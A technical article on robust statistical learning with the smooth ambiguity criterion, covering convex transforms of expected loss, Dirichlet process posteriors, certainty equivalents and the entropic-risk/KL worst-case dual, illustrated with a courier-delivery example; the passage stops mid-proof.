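# Robust learning by transforming the expected loss before averaging over a posterior

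## The problem and the criterion

Smooth ambiguity-averse learning is a method for choosing a statistical model's parameters when the probability distribution that produces the data is uncertain. The learner assigns weights to many candidate distributions and calculates the average loss under each one for a given choice of parameters. It then applies a curved function to those averages and combines the results into a single score using the weights. The method is ordinary Bayesian averaging if the function is linear, and comes close to planning for the worst candidate if the function is very strongly curved.

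Some notation helps. Write ξ for a data point, θ for whatever the learner chooses (the coefficients of a regression, say, or the weights of a neural network) and h(θ, ξ) for the loss of θ on ξ. If the data follow a distribution p, the expected loss of θ is

R_p(θ) = ∫ h(θ, ξ) p(dξ),

which many papers call "risk". The learner would like to minimise this under the true distribution but has only a sample of n observations. The usual way out is empirical risk minimisation: put weight 1/n on each observed point, call the result the empirical distribution p_n, and minimise R_{p_n}(θ), the average loss on the sample.

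Suppose a shop has records of ten deliveries by a new courier, three of which failed to arrive the next day. The shop must decide what to promise its customers. If it promises next-day delivery, it pays 1 unit for every late parcel. If it promises delivery within the week, it never pays for lateness but loses 0.3 units of business on every order. On the sample, both promises cost an average of 0.3 units per order, so empirical risk minimisation ranks them equally.

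### Sampling error and distribution shift

With only ten records, a courier who is late 15% of the time will quite often have three late parcels, and so will one who is late half the time. This is sampling error, the gap between a sample and the distribution that produced it, and more records from the same courier would close it.

Distribution shift is a difference between the distribution that produced the training data and the one that produces the data the model is used on. If the courier shuts its nearest depot in March, the shop could have a million records from January and February and still make wrong delivery promises in April. Li (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, similarly distinguishes a source environment from a target environment, and notes that existing guarantees for robust methods mostly concern either the source or an adversarial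 worst case, leaving performance in the shifted environment underexplored.

*Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (Blanchet, Li and colleagues, 2024) also separates these two failures and adds contamination, where outliers or measurement errors corrupt the sample. A statistician guards against trouble that comes after the decision by being pessimistic, but when the sample is already corrupt, she can be somewhat optimistic and look for the most favourable clean distribution that could underlie it. The smooth ambiguity criterion is pessimistic. Its posterior describes the source of the data, so its natural target is sampling error, and it is harder to say how much shift it also covers.

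### Two familiar remedies

One remedy is distributionally robust optimisation, which Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024) survey in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*. The learner defines an ambiguity set, a family of distributions consistent with what it knows, and picks the θ with the smallest worst-case expected loss over that set. Early ambiguity sets contained every distribution with a few specified moments. Herbert Scarf used one in 1958 for a newsvendor who knew only the mean and variance of demand. But very different distributions can share these moments, so such sets keep implausible members that ample data would rule out. Later sets contain all distributions within some radius of a reference, typically the empirical distribution, and the learner can shrink the radius as data accumulate. *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (2026) treats adversarial training,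 in which a model learns from inputs perturbed to fool it, as a special case whose set allows only small displacements of individual inputs.

The shape of the set depends on which failures the learner wants to guard against. *From Distributional Robustness to Robust Statistics* (2024) describes a set with separate allowances for statistical error and shift. It measures statistical error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is built on likelihood ratios, and shift by the total variation distance, which is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. If the loss has no upper bound, even a tiny allowance for shift makes the worst-case expected loss infinite, because a small amount of probability can be moved onto outcomes with arbitrarily large losses.

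An ambiguity set also assigns no weights to the possibilities it contains. Suppose the shop considers two possibilities, a courier who is late 10% of the time and one who is late 50% of the time. The next-day promise has a worst-case expected loss of 0.5, compared with 0.3 for promising delivery within the week, so the shop promises delivery within the week. It would do the same even if its evidence made the better courier 99% likely, as long as the worse one stayed in the set. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2002), in the working version of *A Smooth Model of Decision Making Under Ambiguity*, raised a related complaint about the economists' form of the worst-case rule. A larger set may mean that the decision maker knows less, or that she is more cautious about what she does not know, and the rule provides no way to tell which.

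The other remedy, which is Bayesian, keeps the weights. It puts a prior over candidate distributions and updates it on the sample to get a posterior Q. The prior is over distributions of the data, whereas in most Bayesian statistics it is over the parameter θ. As Bariletto and Ho (2024) stress in *Bayesian Nonparametrics Meets Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization*, θ therefore remains an ordinary variable to optimise and need not belong to any model of how the data arise. Since p is now random, R_p(θ) is random too, and the obvious next step is to average it over Q.

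### What averaging leaves out

The average simplifies in two lines:

∫ R_p(θ) Q(dp) = ∫ [ ∫ h(θ, ξ) p(dξ) ] Q(dp)

= ∫ h(θ, ξ) p̄(dξ) = R_p̄(θ), where p̄(dξ) = ∫ p(dξ) Q(dp).

The first line applies the definition of expected loss. The second swaps the order of the two averages, which is valid when the loss is bounded. The distribution p̄ is the posterior predictive, a mixture of all the candidates in proportion to their posterior weights. A Bayesian would use it to forecast the next data point.

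So a learner who averages over Q minimises the expected loss under a single distribution, p̄. Any two posteriors with the same p̄ produce the same objective for every θ, however much their candidates disagree. If the shop gives equal weight to the 10% courier and the 50% courier, its predictive late rate is 30%, and it does the same calculation as a shop whose courier is known to be late 30% of the time. Both shops find that the two promises have the same expected cost. But the first shop's cost under the next-day promise depends heavily on which courier it has hired, while its cost under the weekly promise does not depend on the courier.

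Bariletto and Ho object that averaging over the posterior treats the predictive distribution like an objectively known one, although the beliefs behind it are partly subjective. A traditional Bayesian may well answer that a posterior is meant to be used this way.

### The criterion

The smooth ambiguity criterion inserts a transform between the two averages. The learner minimises

V(θ) = ∫ φ(R_p(θ)) Q(dp).

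The inner expectation R_p(θ) averages the loss over random outcomes with the distribution p held fixed. The criterion then applies the transform φ to this expected loss for each candidate distribution and averages the results using weights from the posterior Q. Bariletto and Ho require φ to be continuous, strictly increasing and convex, and assume the loss lies between zero and a finite bound.

The position of φ matters as much as its shape. If the learner instead transformed the loss on each data point, and averaged φ(h(θ, ξ)) first over ξ and then over p, the two averages would again collapse into one, with φ(h) in place of h. Such a transform can penalize large individual losses, but it cannot account for disagreement between candidates. A linear φ also fails, wherever it is applied. Klibanoff and colleagues note that in the economic model, the two layers of probability reduce to one only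 when φ is linear.

The predictive distribution is still useful as a benchmark. *A unified decision model for Bayesian ambiguity and non-affine statistics* (2026) defines a basic notion of ambiguity aversion by comparing a position's score under ambiguity with its score when the predictive model is the truth. A stronger notion in the same paper requires the evaluation to worsen whenever the candidates spread further apart in a precise sense.

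The rule comes from economics, where Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005) presented it in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*. Their decision maker holds a subjective probability over the distributions she considers relevant. She computes the expected utility of an act under each distribution, transforms it, and averages the results using that probability. They derived this formula from axioms on preferences. Its main appeal was that it separates ambiguity, which is a feature of her beliefs, from her attitude to ambiguity, which is a matter of taste captured by the shape of the transform. The worst-case rule is the limit of infinite aversion to ambiguity. In 2024, Bariletto and Ho replaced the utility with a loss and the subjective probability with a posterior computed from data. *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (Bariletto, Nguyen and Ho, 2025) extended the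 method to data from several related sources and added a procedure that filters out poorly fitting observations during training.

### Convex for losses, concave for utilities

Moving from utility to loss flips a sign, which is easy to miss because both literatures call the transform φ. Economists maximise utility, so for them a concave φ expresses aversion to ambiguity, and a convex φ describes an ambiguity-prone decision maker, as in *Equity and Aggregate Ambiguity* (2026). Bariletto and Ho minimise a loss, so their ambiguity-averse φ is convex.

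To keep the two apart, let ψ be the transform for expected utility and φ the transform for expected loss. If utility is minus the loss, the expected utility of θ under p is −R_p(θ). Set ψ(u) = −φ(−u). Then

∫ ψ(−R_p(θ)) Q(dp) = −∫ φ(R_p(θ)) Q(dp),

and maximising the left side is the same task as minimising V(θ). The minus sign inside φ mirrors the curve left to right, which leaves its convexity alone. The minus sign outside turns it upside down. So ψ is concave when φ is convex, and the two conventions describe one attitude.

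Someone who carries the economists' concave function into a minimisation without this change gets a learner who seeks out ambiguity. The shop's two promises show it, with equal weight on the two couriers and t standing for the expected loss:

| Promise | Expected loss, 10% courier | Expected loss, 50% courier | Plain average | Average of t² (convex) | Average of √t (concave) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
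| Next day | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.13 | 0.512 |
| Within the week | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.548 |

The shop that minimises the average of squares promises delivery within the week, while the shop that minimises the average of square roots promises next-day delivery. The second shop chooses next-day delivery only because the cost of that promise varies with the courier.

### The Dirichlet process

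Everything so far applies to any posterior. Bariletto and Ho use the Dirichlet process, which Ferguson (1973) introduced in *A Bayesian Analysis of Some Nonparametric Problems*. A prior over distributions should cover a wide range of them and lead to an analytically tractable posterior. Ferguson observed that these two goals tend to conflict, and he proposed the Dirichlet process to address this.

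The Dirichlet process has two parameters: a base distribution p0, which is the prior guess at the data distribution, and a concentration α > 0. Each draw from the process is itself a distribution p. By definition, for every partition of the outcome space into finitely many pieces A₁, …, A_k, the probabilities p(A₁), …, p(A_k) follow a Dirichlet distribution (a standard distribution over lists of probabilities that sum to one) with parameters αp0(A₁), …, αp0(A_k). The average of p(A) over draws is p0(A), and its variance is p0(A)(1 − p0(A))/(α + 1), so a large α keeps the draws close to p0. Teh notes in the encyclopedia entry *Dirichlet Process* that one can measure α in units of observations.

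The update rule shows why. After n observations, the posterior is again a Dirichlet process, with concentration α + n and base distribution

p̄ = [α/(α + n)] p0 + [n/(α + n)] p_n.

This new base distribution is also the posterior predictive. The prior guess counts for as much as α data points would.

In the example of the shop with ten records, suppose that α = 2 and that the prior guess gives even odds of a late parcel. The two pieces, late and on time, each have parameter 2 × 1/2 = 1. A Dirichlet distribution with two pieces is a Beta distribution, here Beta(1, 1), which makes every late rate from 0 to 1 equally plausible before any data. Adding the counts of three late parcels and seven on-time ones to the parameters gives Beta(4, 8), with concentration 12. In the predictive distribution each record has weight 1/12 and the prior guess has weight 2/12, so the predicted late rate is 3/12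 + (2/12)(1/2) = 1/3, a little above the sample's 0.3. The posterior standard deviation of the late rate is about 0.13.

Draws from a Dirichlet process are discrete with probability one, even when p0 is smooth. Ferguson listed this as a drawback because samples from such a draw eventually repeat values. Discreteness matters less here because the criterion uses each draw only to average a loss. For averages of well-behaved functions, weak approximation is enough, and Teh notes that draws can approximate any distribution on the support of p0 arbitrarily closely in that sense.

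With this posterior, plain averaging gives an objective that statisticians already know well:

R_p̄(θ) = [n/(α + n)] R_{p_n}(θ) + [α/(α + n)] R_{p0}(θ).

This criterion contains the sample average plus a term that pulls θ towards values that do well under the prior guess, p0. As α goes to zero, the extra term vanishes, leaving empirical risk minimisation. In linear regression with squared loss, Bariletto and Ho take p0 to be a standard normal distribution over the inputs and the response jointly. The expected loss under p0 is then 1 plus the sum of squared coefficients, so minimising R_p̄(θ) amounts to ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients, with penalty strength α/n. This steadies the estimate, but the penalty comes entirely from p0. The width of the posterior, 0.13 in the shop's case, has no effect until the learner applies a convex φ to the expected loss before averaging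 over the posterior.

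## How curvature turns disagreement between models into a penalty

The size of that effect depends on how sharply φ bends. Suppose there are two candidate distributions, and the posterior gives each a weight of one half. Decision A has an expected loss of 0.4 under one distribution and 0.6 under the other, while decision B has 0.1 and 0.8. A learner who takes plain averages picks B, because its average is 0.45 and A's is 0.50, even though B's expected loss differs by 0.7 between the two distributions and A's by only 0.2.

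Unlike the shop's two promises, these decisions have different average losses. A's is 0.05 higher, so a mild curve may not be enough to make A worth choosing.

### Certainty equivalents

V(θ) is awkward to interpret because φ has changed its units. Applying the inverse of φ brings it back to the scale of the loss:

C(θ) = φ⁻¹( ∫ φ(R_p(θ)) Q(dp) ).

This is the certainty equivalent, the sure expected loss that the criterion ranks equal to the uncertain one. Since φ is increasing, any θ that minimises V(θ) also minimises C(θ). The ambiguity premium is C(θ) minus the posterior mean of R_p(θ), and it is never negative when φ is convex. For ordinary gambles, *Neilson's Weak vs. Strong Loss Aversion* (2026) defines the premium as the mean minus the certainty equivalent, since a gambler wants a large payoff.

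Bariletto and Ho use the exponential transform φ(t) = β exp(t/β) − β, where β is a positive number that the learner chooses. The constants are there for convenience: they make φ(0) = 0 and give the curve a slope of 1 at zero, so that φ(t) approaches the straight line t as β grows. Inverting φ gives

C(θ) = β log ∫ exp(R_p(θ)/β) Q(dp).

With β = 2, the two decisions come out as

C(A) = 2 log( ½e^0.2 + ½e^0.3 ) ≈ 0.5025,

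C(B) = 2 log( ½e^0.05 + ½e^0.4 ) ≈ 0.4805.

B is still the better choice, because its premium of about 0.03 is smaller than its lead of 0.05. With β = 0.5, the same formula gives 0.5099 for A and 0.5636 for B, so A is clearly better. The choice switches at β ≈ 1.1, where both certainty equivalents are about 0.5045.

### The mean-variance expansion

The logarithms hide a simple pattern, which a Taylor expansion brings out. Fix θ, write R for the random expected loss R_p(θ), and let m and s² be its posterior mean and variance. Expanding φ(R) around m and averaging over the posterior gives

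∫ φ(R) Q(dp) ≈ φ(m) + φ′(m) · 0 + ½φ″(m)s²,

where the middle term vanishes because R − m averages to zero. The left side equals φ(C) by the definition of C. If C is close to m, then φ(C) ≈ φ(m) + φ′(m)(C − m). Setting the two expressions equal and solving for C gives

C ≈ m + ½γ(m)s², with γ(t) = φ″(t)/φ′(t).

So the ambiguity premium is roughly half the curvature coefficient γ times the posterior variance of the expected loss. For the exponential transform, γ = 1/β at every t.

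Kenneth Arrow and John Pratt derived this kind of approximation for gambles with known odds. In *Alpha as Ambiguity*, Maccheroni, Marinacci and Ruffino (2013) derived its analogue for the smooth ambiguity model and used it to build a mean-variance theory of investment adjusted for ambiguity. In that theory, an investor who becomes more averse to ambiguity holds a smaller position in the ambiguous asset.

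The variance in the formula measures how much a decision's average loss differs between candidate distributions, not how much its loss differs between data points. A decision's loss can therefore vary widely from one data point to the next without incurring a penalty, provided that every candidate distribution gives it the same average loss.

The premium is also quadratic in the disagreement. If the expected losses under two equally weighted distributions are m + d and m − d, a worst-case learner adds d to the mean, while the smooth criterion adds about d²/(2β). Halving the disagreement halves the worst-case premium but cuts the smooth one to a quarter, so small disagreements add very little to the smooth criterion. Klibanoff and colleagues make the related point that the smooth model's indifference curves lack the kinks that the worst-case rule produces.

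Here is how the approximation does on the example:

| β | A, exact | A, approximate | B, exact | B, approximate | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5025 | 0.5025 | 0.4805 | 0.4806 | B |
| 0.5 | 0.5099 | 0.5100 | 0.5636 | 0.5725 | A |
| 0.1 | 0.5434 | 0.5500 | 0.7308 | 1.0625 | A |

The expansion is nearly exact at β = 2, and it puts the switching point at β = 1.125, close to the true value of 1.105. At β = 0.1 it gives B a certainty equivalent of 1.0625, even though B's expected loss is at most 0.8 under either distribution. The true certainty equivalent never exceeds the worst expected loss and approaches it as β goes to zero, but the expansion can exceed it. The expansion is accurate when the spread of R is small compared with β, and B's expected losses lie 0.35 either side of their mean, which is more than three times β here.

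The example also makes the approximation look too accurate, because two equally likely values are symmetric around their mean. Consider two more decisions, C and D. C has an expected loss of 0.4 with posterior probability 0.9 and 0.9 with probability 0.1. D has an expected loss of 0.5 with probability 0.9 and zero with probability 0.1. Both have mean 0.45 and variance 0.0225, so at β = 0.1 the expansion gives 0.5625 for each. The exact values are 0.676 for C and 0.490 for D. For the exponential transform, the next term in the series is the third central moment of R divided by 6β². This term is positive when the posterior has a long tail of models with high expected loss, as it does for C, and it grows quickly as β falls. A learner who replaced the criterion with a mean plus a variance penalty would therefore underestimate the risk she probably cares about most, an unlikely distribution under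 which the decision does very badly.

### Why γ measures robustness and φ does not

Suppose one learner uses φ and another uses 10φ + 3. The second learner's criterion is always ten times the first's plus 3, so both rank all decisions identically and have the same certainty equivalents. But the second learner's transform has ten times the slope and ten times the second derivative, so the steepness or bend of a plotted φ doesn't show how cautious a learner is. The ratio φ″/φ′ is the same for both learners, because differentiating removes the 3 and dividing cancels the factor of ten.

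The coefficient γ also contains everything about φ that matters. It is the derivative of log φ′, so integrating it recovers φ′ up to a constant factor:

φ′(t₂)/φ′(t₁) = exp( ∫ γ(t) dt ), with the integral running from t₁ to t₂.

When the learner adjusts θ slightly, the criterion changes by the sum of the small changes in each R_p(θ), each multiplied by the posterior weight of p and by φ′(R_p(θ)). So φ′ acts as an extra weight that is larger for distributions under which θ does badly. Bariletto and Ho call this a "soft worst-case scenario". For decision B at β = 2, the extra weight on the distribution with expected loss 0.8 is exp(0.7/2) ≈ 1.4 times the extra weight on the one with 0.1. At β = 0.5 it is about 4.1 times. For A at β = 0.5 the ratio is only 1.5, because A's two expected losses are close together.

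If one transform has a larger γ than another at every t, its certainty equivalent is at least as high for every decision and every posterior. If the two γ curves cross, which learner is more averse depends on how large the expected losses are.

### Families of transform

The exponential transform is the one whose γ is constant. Klibanoff and colleagues derive it, in its concave form for utilities, as the special case of constant ambiguity aversion. Adding a constant c to every loss multiplies exp(R/β) by exp(c/β) for every candidate, which raises every certainty equivalent by c and leaves the ranking unchanged. This is useful in machine learning because many losses have an arbitrary zero. For example, the negative log-likelihood of a continuous outcome shifts by a constant if the outcome is recorded in centimetres instead of metres, and that change should not affect how cautious the model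 is. The exponential also makes the criterion equivalent to a worst case over reweighted posteriors, with a Kullback–Leibler penalty on the reweighting.

Its weights grow without limit, however. At β = 0.1, a distribution with 1% posterior probability and an expected loss 1 unit above all the others has more than 200 times the influence of the rest combined. This is the intended behaviour only if the 1% is a considered judgement rather than an artefact of a vague prior.

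Power transforms, φ(t) = t^k with k > 1, have γ(t) = (k − 1)/t and require positive losses. Their certainty equivalent is a power mean, so doubling every loss doubles it and leaves the ranking unchanged. But adding a constant to every loss can now change the ranking. With k = 2, the certainty equivalent is 0.510 for A and 0.570 for B, so A ranks better. After adding 1 to every loss, the values are 1.503 for A and 1.492 for B, so B ranks better.

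Economists use the same family on the utility side. In *Uniqueness of Recursive Utility with Unbounded Consumption and Non-Expected Utility* (2026), a consumer is unsure which of two growth regimes she is in, and the certainty equivalent of her consumption growth is

{ μ exp(ηa₁) + (1 − μ) exp(ηa₂) }^(1/η).

Here μ is her probability for the first regime, a₁ and a₂ are the logarithms of certainty-equivalent growth within each regime, and η sets her attitude to ambiguity. Taking the logarithm of the whole expression gives an exponential certainty equivalent of a₁ and a₂. A power transform is therefore an exponential transform applied to logarithms, so it responds to ratios between models, whereas the exponential responds to differences.

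Power functions express different attitudes to ambiguity when applied to losses instead of utilities. *Absolute and Relative Ambiguity Attitudes* (2024) characterises decision makers who become less averse to ambiguity, and so worry less about which model is right, as their baseline utility rises. A concave power of a positive utility behaves this way. For a learner who minimises losses, the same attitude requires γ to increase with the expected loss t, but a power of the loss makes γ decrease with t, so γ is highest near zero loss. One transform for which γ increases is φ(t) = −log(M − t), for losses that stay below M. Its coefficient is γ(t) = 1/(M − t), which rises steeply as the expected loss nears M.

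Convexity alone guarantees very little about how a learner treats bad models. *Decision theory and the "almost implies near" phenomenon* (2025) gives the example of the utility transform z − e^z, which is strictly concave and so counts as averse to ambiguity. Its counterpart for losses is t + e^(−t), which stays within 1 of t when the loss is positive. Its γ is about 1.5 at an expected loss of 0.5 and below 0.01 at an expected loss of 5. A learner with this transform is therefore sensitive to differences among good models but practically just averages over bad ones.

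A third option is a transform that stays flat up to a threshold τ and then rises, such as φ(t) = max(t − τ, 0). It suits, for example, an engineer whose component must keep its expected error below some limit. A candidate distribution contributes nothing if the decision's expected loss under it is at most τ, and otherwise contributes the excess over τ. With τ = 0.5, A scores 0.05 and B scores 0.15. A has the lower score for any threshold between 0.2 and 0.8. Above 0.8 both decisions score zero, so the criterion does not distinguish them from each other or from a much better decision. Bariletto and Ho rule out such transforms by requiring φ to be strictly increasing.

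A smooth version, φ(t) = w log(1 + exp((t − τ)/w)) with a small width w, avoids the ties because it is strictly increasing. It is also convex. Well below the threshold it behaves like an exponential transform with β = w, and well above the threshold it is close to a straight line. Its slope never exceeds 1, so a distribution with a very high expected loss can't get unlimited weight.

| Transform | γ(t) | Weight of B's bad distribution relative to its good one | C(A) | C(B) |
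|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, β = 0.5 | 2 | 4.1 | 0.510 | 0.564 |
| Square, t² | 1/t | 8 | 0.510 | 0.570 |
| −log(1 − t) | 1/(1 − t) | 4.5 | 0.510 | 0.576 |
| max(t − 0.5, 0) | 0 above 0.5, undefined below | good one has no weight | 0.550 | 0.650 |

The three smooth transforms in the table give nearly the same results because the expansion near the mean depends on φ only through γ, and γ is close to 2 for all three around the middle of the range. The choice of family matters more when expected losses vary by an order of magnitude between decisions or between candidate distributions.

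### Units

With the exponential transform, β has the units of the loss. Dividing every loss by 1,000 while keeping β fixed changes the exponent from R/β to R/(1,000β). This is equivalent to keeping the original losses and multiplying β by 1,000, so the learner's effective aversion falls by a factor of 1,000. At β = 0.5, the original losses favour A. After the division, B's lead of 0.00005 far exceeds its premium of about 0.0000001, so the learner chooses B. To keep the original choice, the learner must divide β by 1,000 as well.

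This is easy to do by accident. An analyst who switches from metres to kilometres divides an absolute error by a thousand and a squared error by a million. Rescaling the loss to keep an optimiser stable, as Bariletto and Ho do in their simulations, has the same effect. Under plain averaging the rescaling is harmless because it multiplies the whole objective by a constant, which may be why analysts are tempted to treat it as a numerical detail here too.

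In the smooth ambiguity examples in *Decision theory and the "almost implies near" phenomenon*, the choices that depart substantially from expected utility involve large stakes. The paper also gives conditions under which a smooth ambiguity criterion stays within a fixed distance of expected utility computed with the average of the candidate distributions. Similarly, if a learner's losses are all tiny compared with β, using the convex transform is nearly the same as taking an ordinary Bayesian average.

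β therefore indicates robustness only when compared with the spread of the expected loss across the posterior. Dividing that spread by β gives a ratio with no units. For B, the standard deviation is 0.35, so the ratio is 0.175 at β = 2 and 0.7 at β = 0.5.

### Ways to choose β

One way to choose the transform is to infer it from a person's choices, and Klibanoff and colleagues show how to do this in principle. Her choices between lotteries with known odds determine a utility function u, and her choices between bets on which distribution is right determine another, v. For a manager with forecasts from several experts, for example, such a bet amounts to a bet on which expert is best informed. The transform for expected utility is then ψ = v ∘ u⁻¹, and ambiguity aversion means that she is more cautious when betting on distributions than when betting on known odds.

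In the two-model example, we could find β just by asking what known expected loss the person would accept in exchange for decision B. If she answers 0.50, her premium is 0.05, and solving C(B) = 0.50 gives β ≈ 1.2. If she only picks A over B, we learn just that her β is below about 1.1. In *Implied Ambiguity*, Hara and Honda (2018) study the corresponding problem for investors and find necessary and sufficient conditions for a given portfolio to be optimal for some ambiguity-averse investor. They also have a result on the smallest coefficient of ambiguity aversion.

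Elicitation is harder when the person's beliefs are also unknown, since a cautious choice may come from wide uncertainty or from strong aversion. *Eliciting ambiguity with mixing bets* (2019) tries to recover the range of probabilities a person considers possible for an event from how she mixes bets on it. Under smooth preferences, this works well when her aversion is strong, but it gives only conservative bounds on the range when her aversion is moderate and the prizes differ little in utility. A learner with a computed posterior has an easier task because only β is unknown, not Q. But few people have firm intuitions about what premium they would accept in units of log-loss.

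The learner can choose β without the interview by cross-validation, training with several values and keeping the one with the lowest loss on held-out data. Bariletto and Ho describe cross-validation only for the concentration α of the Dirichlet process. In their linear regression simulation, they compare β = 1 with the limit of infinite β, which is plain averaging. Bariletto and colleagues recommend setting the concentration parameters of their extended model by cross-validation, or by expert judgment where the field is well understood. They also give no procedure for choosing β. Their convergence theorem requires β to increase without limit as the sample grows, but it doesn't specify what β should be for a given sample.

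Cross-validation may be the wrong tool for choosing β. Selecting for low average held-out loss leads to a cautious β only if caution lowers that average, but a person who would choose A in the example knowingly accepts a higher average. Selecting β on the average plus some measure of variation between folds would suit the purpose better, although the learner would then have to decide how heavily to weigh the variation, which is much the same question as choosing β. Held-out data from the training source also contain no information about a future shift.

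The remaining option is to work backwards from a premium. If the learner will give up at most π in average loss to avoid a posterior variance of s², the expansion gives β ≈ s²/(2π). For B, with s² = 0.1225 and π = 0.05, this is 1.225, against an exact answer of 1.21. Maccheroni and colleagues recommend their version of the approximation for calibration exercises on asset prices because it is tractable, which helps here too. The learner must measure s² at a reference decision, and the minimiser of the plain average is a natural choice. She should then check the result against the exact certainty equivalent, particularly if the posterior is skewed.

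A β calibrated this way applies only to one problem and one sample size. Posterior variance shrinks as data accumulate, so a fixed β produces a smaller and smaller premium. Keeping the premium constant would mean lowering β as the data accumulate, which is the reverse of what the convergence theorem requires. Hansen and Miao (2018), in *Aversion to ambiguity and model misspecification in dynamic stochastic environments*, address a version of this difficulty for decision makers who learn over time, using simple learning problems to work out how to parameterise ambiguity aversion across environments.

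## The exponential transform and its relation to entropic risk

With the exponential transform, the certainty equivalent of a decision θ is

C(θ) = β log ∫ exp(R_p(θ)/β) Q(dp).

In mathematical finance, β log E[exp(X/β)] is called the entropic risk of the random loss X. So C(θ) is the entropic risk of the expected loss R_p(θ), which is random because the learner has only a posterior over p. "Entropic" refers to relative entropy, or Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which links the criterion to a worst case.

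### The worst reweighting of the posterior

For two distributions P and Q over the same candidates, the KL divergence is

KL(P‖Q) = ∫ log(dP/dQ) dP,

where dP/dQ is the factor by which P changes the weight that Q gives each candidate. With a finite list of candidates this is the sum of P_i log(P_i/Q_i). It is zero if P and Q agree, positive otherwise, and infinite if P puts weight on candidates that Q rules out.

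Now imagine an opponent who may replace the posterior Q with any other weighting P in order to make θ look bad, but who pays β for each unit of KL divergence. The certainty equivalent is the best score he can get:

C(θ) = max over P of { E_P[R_p(θ)] − β KL(P‖Q) }.

Bariletto and Ho take this equivalence from the economists Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues (2011), who obtained it within a general theory of ambiguity-averse preferences. For bounded losses there is a direct proof. Write R for R_p(θ) and Z for ∫ exp(R/β) dQ, so that C = β log Z. Let P* be the posterior with each candidate's weight multiplied by exp(R/β)/Z. Then log(dP*/dQ) = R/β − log Z, and for any P with finite KL(P‖Q),

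KL(P‖P*) = KL(P‖Q) − E_P[R]/β + log Z.

Multiplying by β and rearranging gives

E_P[R] − β KL(P‖Q) = C − β KL(P‖P*).

The left side is the opponent's score. Since KL(P‖P*) is never negative, the score is at most C, and it reaches C only when P = P*. The opponent therefore does best by weighting each candidate in proportion to its posterior probability times exp(R_p(θ)/β).

*The Geometry of Heterogeneous Extremes* (2026) traces the formula to Donsker and Varadhan (1975). For unbounded losses, it requires exp(R/β) to have a finite mean and gives a slightly stronger condition that guarantees P* attains the maximum. Heavy-tailed losses can violate both conditions. *On the Injective Norm of Sums of Random Tensors* (2025) gives the same short proof as above but uses the formula for a quite different purpose.

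Decision B from the previous section has expected losses of 0.1 and 0.8 under two equally likely models. With β = 0.5, the tilted weights are proportional to exp(0.2) ≈ 1.22 and exp(1.6) ≈ 4.95, so P* gives about 0.20 to the first model and 0.80 to the second. The table compares P* with some other choices open to the opponent.

| Weight on good model | Weight on bad model | Mean expected loss | Price paid, β KL | Score |
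|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.450 | 0 | 0.450 |
| 0.300 | 0.700 | 0.590 | 0.041 | 0.549 |
| 0.198 | 0.802 | 0.662 | 0.098 | 0.564 |
| 0.100 | 0.900 | 0.730 | 0.184 | 0.546 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.800 | 0.347 | 0.453 |

Moving all the weight to the bad model is hardly better for the opponent than leaving the posterior alone.

Setting P = Q in the rearranged identity also shows that the ambiguity premium, C minus the posterior mean, is exactly β KL(Q‖P*). The mean-variance expansion only approximates it. For B, the premium is 0.5 × 0.227 ≈ 0.114.

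If the loss is convex in θ, the learner's optimal θ also minimises the ordinary average loss under the P* for that θ. From her final choice alone, we could therefore mistake her for an ordinary Bayesian with a more pessimistic posterior. But P* changes with the decision. At β = 0.5, the opponent gives the worse model a weight of 0.80 against B and 0.60 against A, which has expected losses of 0.4 and 0.6 under the two models.

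The same formula appears with the opposite sign in PAC-Bayesian learning theory, which bounds the error of randomised predictors. In *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (2021), the learner chooses a distribution over parameters to minimise the average training loss plus a KL penalty. The solution, the Gibbs posterior, gives more weight to parameters with low loss. In the robust learning problem, θ is a single value, and the opponent gives more weight to data distributions with high loss.

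### A price or a budget

Many robust methods give the opponent a budget instead of a price. He may then choose any P with KL(P‖Q) ≤ ρ, free of charge. Melo (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Rational Inattention*, relates the two for a decision maker who distrusts her prior. The worst case under a budget is

min over λ > 0 of { λρ + λ log ∫ exp(R/λ) dQ },

which is entropic risk with λ in place of β, plus λρ. At ρ = 0 this is the plain mean, so entropic risk is not the budget rule with a budget of zero. Melo instead matches each positive budget to a price at which the two problems agree.

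The KL limit that matches a given penalty depends on the decision, however. At β = 0.5, the opponent uses a KL divergence of 0.196 against B and 0.020 against A. With a fixed limit of 0.196, he would give the worse model a weight of 0.80 against either decision. This would add 0.21 to B's mean and 0.06 to A's, in proportion to the gaps of 0.7 and 0.2 between the two models' expected losses. With the penalty, the net increases are 0.11 and 0.01. Small disagreements between models therefore add much less to the learner's objective under a penalty than under a fixed limit.

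### From plain averaging to the worst data point

When β is large, exp(R/β) is close to 1 + R/β, so C(θ) tends to the posterior mean as β goes to infinity. In this limit, the penalty for changing the weights is too large for the opponent to gain from any change.

For small β, suppose that candidates with total posterior probability q all give θ an expected loss of at least r. The integral in C(θ) is then at least q exp(r/β), which gives

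C(θ) ≥ r − β log(1/q).

As β goes to zero, the last term vanishes for any positive q. Let M be the highest expected loss in the posterior's support, or more precisely the smallest number that R_p(θ) exceeds with probability zero. C(θ) cannot exceed M, and the bound applies to every r below M, so C(θ) tends to M. The bound also shows how rare a candidate must be before the learner can neglect it at a given β. With β = 0.1 and q = 0.01, the bound subtracts 0.46 from r, so a 1% chance of an expected loss of 0.9 guarantees only that C(θ) ≥ 0.44. With β = 0.01, the same chance guarantees that C(θ) ≥ 0.85.

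With a finite list of candidates, M is the expected loss under the worst candidate (0.8 for B). With a Dirichlet process posterior, M is usually much larger. Fix θ, and suppose that the loss h(θ, ξ) is continuous in the data point ξ and that the base distribution p0 gives positive probability to every open region of the data space. Let H be the supremum of the loss over all ξ.

1. Every R_p(θ) is an average of losses, so M ≤ H.
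2. For any small ε > 0, continuity gives an open region A where the loss exceeds H − ε.
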